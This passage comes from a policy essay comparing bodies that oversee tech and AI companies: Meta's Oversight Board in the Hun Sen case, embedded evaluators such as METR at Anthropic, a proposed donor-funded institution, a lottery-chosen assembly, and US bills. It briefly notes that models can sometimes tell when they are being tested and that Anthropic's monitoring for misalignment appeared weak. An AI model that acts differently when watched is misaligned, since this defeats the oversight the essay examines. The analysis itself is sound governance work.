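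Cambodia's foreign ministry then barred 22 people connected with the Board from entering the country, a number also given in an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post. The ministry's statement, quoted in The Diplomat (2023), cited "the principle of sovereignty" and called the recommendation political. The list included Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark.

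Hun Sen was back on Facebook by mid-July. His party won the election on 23 July, and he handed power to his son, Hun Manet.

Meta answered the recommendations on 28 August, in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023). It had removed the video, as required, but refused to suspend the accounts. It said its rule on restricting public figures was meant for crises of limited length, and that conditions in Cambodia had not worsened enough from their usual level to count as one. It argued that if repression never ended, a suspension might not end either, and Cambodians would lose access to their leader's statements. Meta rejected one of the other five recommendations, adopted two in part and was still studying two.

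The worry about endless suspensions is reasonable, but Meta's test favours rulers who have long been repressive. If a leader threatens opponents every year, another threat is not a departure from the usual level. The Board had asked Meta to change the rule for this reason, but Meta rejected that recommendation too.

The next day Cambodia said that Meta could keep operating there but that the 22 people remained banned, according to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*. VOA Khmer reported that the government congratulated Meta. Daron Tan of the International Commission of Jurists told VOA Khmer that many people suspected Meta had decided for business reasons, because it had large investments in Cambodia. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment thought the decision might have been sound, since Hun Sen had left office, but that rejecting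 its own Board's advice made Meta less credible. Meta did not respond to VOA Khmer's questions, and nobody has shown that the government's threats influenced its decision.

Cambodia's response was a clear case of sovereignty backlash, but it affected the scheme less than Uganda's action against GiveDirectly did. Uganda could stop payments by suspending the charity, whereas Cambodia could not keep the video online because Meta deleted it from its own service. The travel ban had very little effect on Board members. The government had much more influence over Meta, because it could expel the company's staff and Meta had business to lose, and only Meta could decide on the account suspension.

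The election was not fair, because the authorities had refused to register the main opposition party in May. Before a fair election, the foreign ministry's complaint about interference would have been a serious objection, since Cambodians had no part in choosing the Board. A UN expert had reported that some judicial staff had close links with the ruling party, so a person frightened by the speech had little hope of a remedy at home. The Board provided one, though more than five months after the broadcast.

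### Who pays Meta's Board

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has handed over. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, Meta committed $130 million at launch, $150 million in 2022, and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years.

The trust protects the Board from sudden punishment but not from a gradual loss of income. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might end it after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure its work through 2028. But Quartz (2026) reported that only half of the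 smaller payment for 2028 had arrived. It also reported that the Board wanted to work with AI companies and that Meta had not moved the idea forward.

Meta now calls the Oversight Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" in Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The report says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but that number doesn't measure the Board's influence because a refusal counts as a response.

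Two of the Board's members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, argue in Tech Policy Press that AI companies should learn from it. They call for overseers who are independent and representative, who apply standards from outside the company, and who publish their decisions and the company's replies. Yoshino also made this case on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Both men have an interest in the model spreading, but their standards are a useful test of what AI companies have set up.

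### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

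The point of working inside is to see problems before a model is finished. Evaluators used to test the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

- A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it.
- The risk depends partly on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model.
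- Models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them.

Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from such arrangements, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because no test of a finished model can show how the company behaved while building it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. All four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. At Anthropic, METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report.

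METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had a right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

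Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is better than undisclosed redactions. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently cannot see it.

METR's earlier work needed fewer such warnings. In a pilot in February and March 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies made no redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two exercises addressed different questions. Still, evaluators who get deeper access will see more trade secrets, and the public may be able to check a smaller share of what they report.

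### What METR could establish in October

On 20 October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods.

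METR was not confident that its methods would detect an increase in the risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The first finding will go out of date as models improve, and METR has said that it may not be able to tell when.

The review also shows why access matters. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion for themselves because the examples remain private.

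METR can sometimes persuade a company to correct itself. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an earlier Anthropic risk report on AI automating research. It published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the second review anticipated. If Anthropic had left the report unchanged, METR could have said so but could not have forced a revision.

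In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

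Gyges wrote this a month before METR's October review, which was blunter about Anthropic than his argument would suggest. Friendships may still affect how hard evaluators look, and outsiders cannot measure that. He is right about the evaluators' authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI can do the same to its four assessors. The risk of bad publicity is some deterrent, as long as the public is paying attention.

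By Yoshino and Lemos's standards, the evaluators do fairly well on independence and partly meet the standard on publication. They are not representative and don't claim to be. The risks they assess would also reach Kenya and Cambodia, but nobody in those countries had a part in choosing the six people in an American office who do the assessing.

The US government could easily block such an arrangement by classifying a company's models or limiting who may see them, but a foreign government has no obvious way to do so because the arrangement requires nothing from it.

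### An institution that donors would start and the UN would inherit

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a body that would work with governments but would not wait for them to found it. One or more philanthropists would give tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years. By the end of that time, the institution and its assets could pass to the UN.

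The argument is that technology changes faster than legislatures can respond, and that a country that regulates alone may lose companies to its neighbours, or at least face threats that they will leave. In 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might withdraw from Europe over a draft rule on disclosing copyrighted training data, then backed down. Harris and Deb want governments to act together, but think each is waiting for others to go first.

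The institution would give legislators technical advice and help them draft AI laws, so that different countries' laws are compatible. Harris and Deb say that even California's legislators lack such advice. A small country's ministry probably has even less. The institution would also design a licensing system for AI models that any country could adopt, watch for harms such as fake sexual images, and help standards bodies cooperate.

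Two items on their list need money or power that the institution would not have. One is to build a worldwide version of a planned American scheme to give researchers computing power. A $30 million gift would provide about $167,000 a year for each of 60 experts, including travel and meetings, and leave nothing for data centres. The other is to require AI companies to reserve some of their computing capacity for researchers, which an institution set up by donors has no power to do.

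Their main precedent is a gift from Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997 while the United States was withholding more than that in dues. He created a foundation to channel the money, and the UN set up its own office to control how UN bodies spent it. The gift is a good precedent for funding an existing institution but a weak one for creating a new institution, because the UN already had members, rules and a mandate.

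Harris and Deb's other example is the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, more than any donor except the United States. They cite this as evidence of what donors can add. It also shows that a private foundation can become more important to a public body than almost any of its member states.

They acknowledge this problem, writing that "philanthropic wealth is never apolitical", that funders' power needs checks, and that the institution would need a democratic mandate to last. But they don't say what the checks would be before the UN takes over, except that civil society should advise the donors. Until then, the donors would appoint the institution's leaders and could close it by not renewing their funding. Deb was a managing director at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation of the kind that might fund the institution.

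The institution could not compel anyone, and legislators would be free to ignore its drafts. Because they would have to pass any law themselves, their voters could hold them responsible for it. This safeguard protects parliaments in rich countries better than those in poor ones. Donors already set the terms of Malawi's cash programme, and a ministry there with no AI specialists might adopt a donor-funded draft with few changes.

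A government could refuse the institution's help or oppose the handover at the UN. It could also treat the advisers as foreign agents. Uganda's 2026 sovereignty law might well cover a foreign-funded team that helps members of parliament write AI laws.

The gap that Harris and Deb wanted to fill has since narrowed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum on AI governance open to all 193 member states. Neither can make binding rules, but anyone proposing a new interim body would now have to explain what it would add.

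### An assembly of citizens chosen by lot

Donors choose the experts in the CIGI design, whereas *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) of ordinary people picked by lottery. The proposal comes from One Project, whose co-founder Justin Rosenstein was an early product leader at Facebook. Assembly members would hear from experts, debate, and decide what AI should be for and which risks are unacceptable. A technical body would turn their decisions into standards. GAIA would also hold public shares in AI companies and administer the sharing of their wealth.

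Selection by lot answers the complaint that insiders choose the members, which applies to every other body in this section. Members chosen by lot have no campaigns for donors to fund and no re-election to worry about. The assembly should also look roughly like the population. If 1,000 people represented the world evenly, Malawi would have two or three seats. Grace, the hypothetical Malawian widow, would have about one chance in eight million of sitting in the assembly, the same as anyone in California.

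A lottery makes an assembly representative but not accountable, because its members serve once and cannot be voted out. The organisers run the lottery and choose the expert witnesses, so they would need closer oversight than the members. One Project does not say who the organisers would be or who would pay them.

The precedents for AI oversight by bodies that states did not create are mostly assemblies that governments called. Citizens in these assemblies advised people who already had the power to act. Ireland's citizens' assemblies helped to settle disputes over same-sex marriage and abortion, but voters made the changes in referendums. The French parliament decided which of the climate convention's proposals became law and weakened many of them, although One Project describes the convention's recommendations as binding. OpenAI paid for experiments in public input in 2023, and these never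 became binding either.

One Project acknowledges that existing governments and institutions would exercise most of the means of enforcement, which it lists as controls on advanced chips, laws such as the EU's AI Act, public shares, taxes, lawsuits and local agreements. It compares GAIA to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states signed treaties that let them in. If GAIA follows that model, states will have to create it, and only the choice of its members will bypass them.

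One Project thinks GAIA could work without China as long as the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips cooperated. That gives those few states a veto, above all the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. One Project wants a design in which no single powerful country can block action, but its enforcement plan doesn't achieve this.

Governments could also interfere with the lottery. A worldwide draw needs a list of people, and in most countries only the state keeps a reliable one. An authoritarian government could supply a list of loyal citizens, refuse to let the people selected travel, or threaten them when they came home. Cambodia barred foreign experts from the country for recommending that Facebook suspend the prime minister's page, and a Cambodian member who voted for something similar would still live under that government.

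One Project cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules. This is evidence that an advisory American panel would have sociological legitimacy. Nobody seems to have asked people in other countries whether they would accept binding decisions from strangers abroad.

### What a law would add

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The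 SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people by acting in unintended ways.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can end it | Whom it can compel | How a government could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta set it up | Meta, by ending its funding | Meta, on individual posts | Expel Meta's staff or block the site |
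| Evaluators inside AI companies | The company | The company | Nobody | Washington could restrict access to the models |
| Interim AI institution | Donors | Donors, or the UN after a handover | Nobody | Refuse its help or oppose the handover |
| Global AI Assembly | A lottery, run by organisers not yet named | Not settled | Nobody, unless governments enforce its decisions | Refuse to enforce them or obstruct the lottery |
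| Regulator in the US bills | The US government | Congress | AI companies that US law reaches | Congress could reject the bills |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do much the same job as METR's staff at Anthropic, but the company could not ask them to leave. Under any of the three proposals, a regulator that found monitoring as weak as METR suspected could also stop a model it judged dangerous, whereas METR can only publish its view, with redactions.

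A US regulator would answer to American politicians, so it would do little to make AI companies accountable to people elsewhere, who have to rely on their own states. That worked when a Kenyan judge ordered World to delete iris scans that local agents had collected in Kenya, but a Kenyan court could hardly order an inspection of a model still in training in San Francisco.

The White House has considered an AI regulator that would fall between a public body and a private one. A Lawfare podcast discussed plans to model it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but it can fine them or expel them from the trade because federal law backs it and a government agency supervises it. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a ministry and still compel companies, though it would carry the same risk of depending on the firms that fund it.

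The main argument for bodies without legal power is that they already exist. METR published at least four assessments of AI companies in 2026 while Congress debated. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, when models will probably have changed a great deal. In Cambodia, too, the Board ruled on a threat that no local institution was likely to punish.

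An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls for a network of oversight boards, watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils" that would be independent of both governments and companies and "answerable only to the public interest". That phrase leaves open who would read these bodies' reports, dismiss their directors or cut their budgets on the public's behalf. So far, a funder or the company itself has filled that role.

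These bodies have criticised the companies they depend on. The Oversight Board overruled Meta and then criticised it in public, and METR called Anthropic's risk report inadequate. But companies have kept control of the conditions under which the bodies work, by cutting the Board's budget and removing METR's evidence. Gyges fears a worse effect, that companies will use friendly evaluators to evade proper oversight. That could happen, though the SAFE AI Act's plan for evaluators inside companies suggests that legislators can also treat private evaluation as a trial run.

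Even without a law, companies could make the present arrangements harder to abandon. Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, which guarantees the Board any money the trust has already received. An AI company could similarly fund its evaluators for several years through a trust it does not control. It could also agree in writing to give them several months' notice before ending their access, and to let them publish a final report without its consent.
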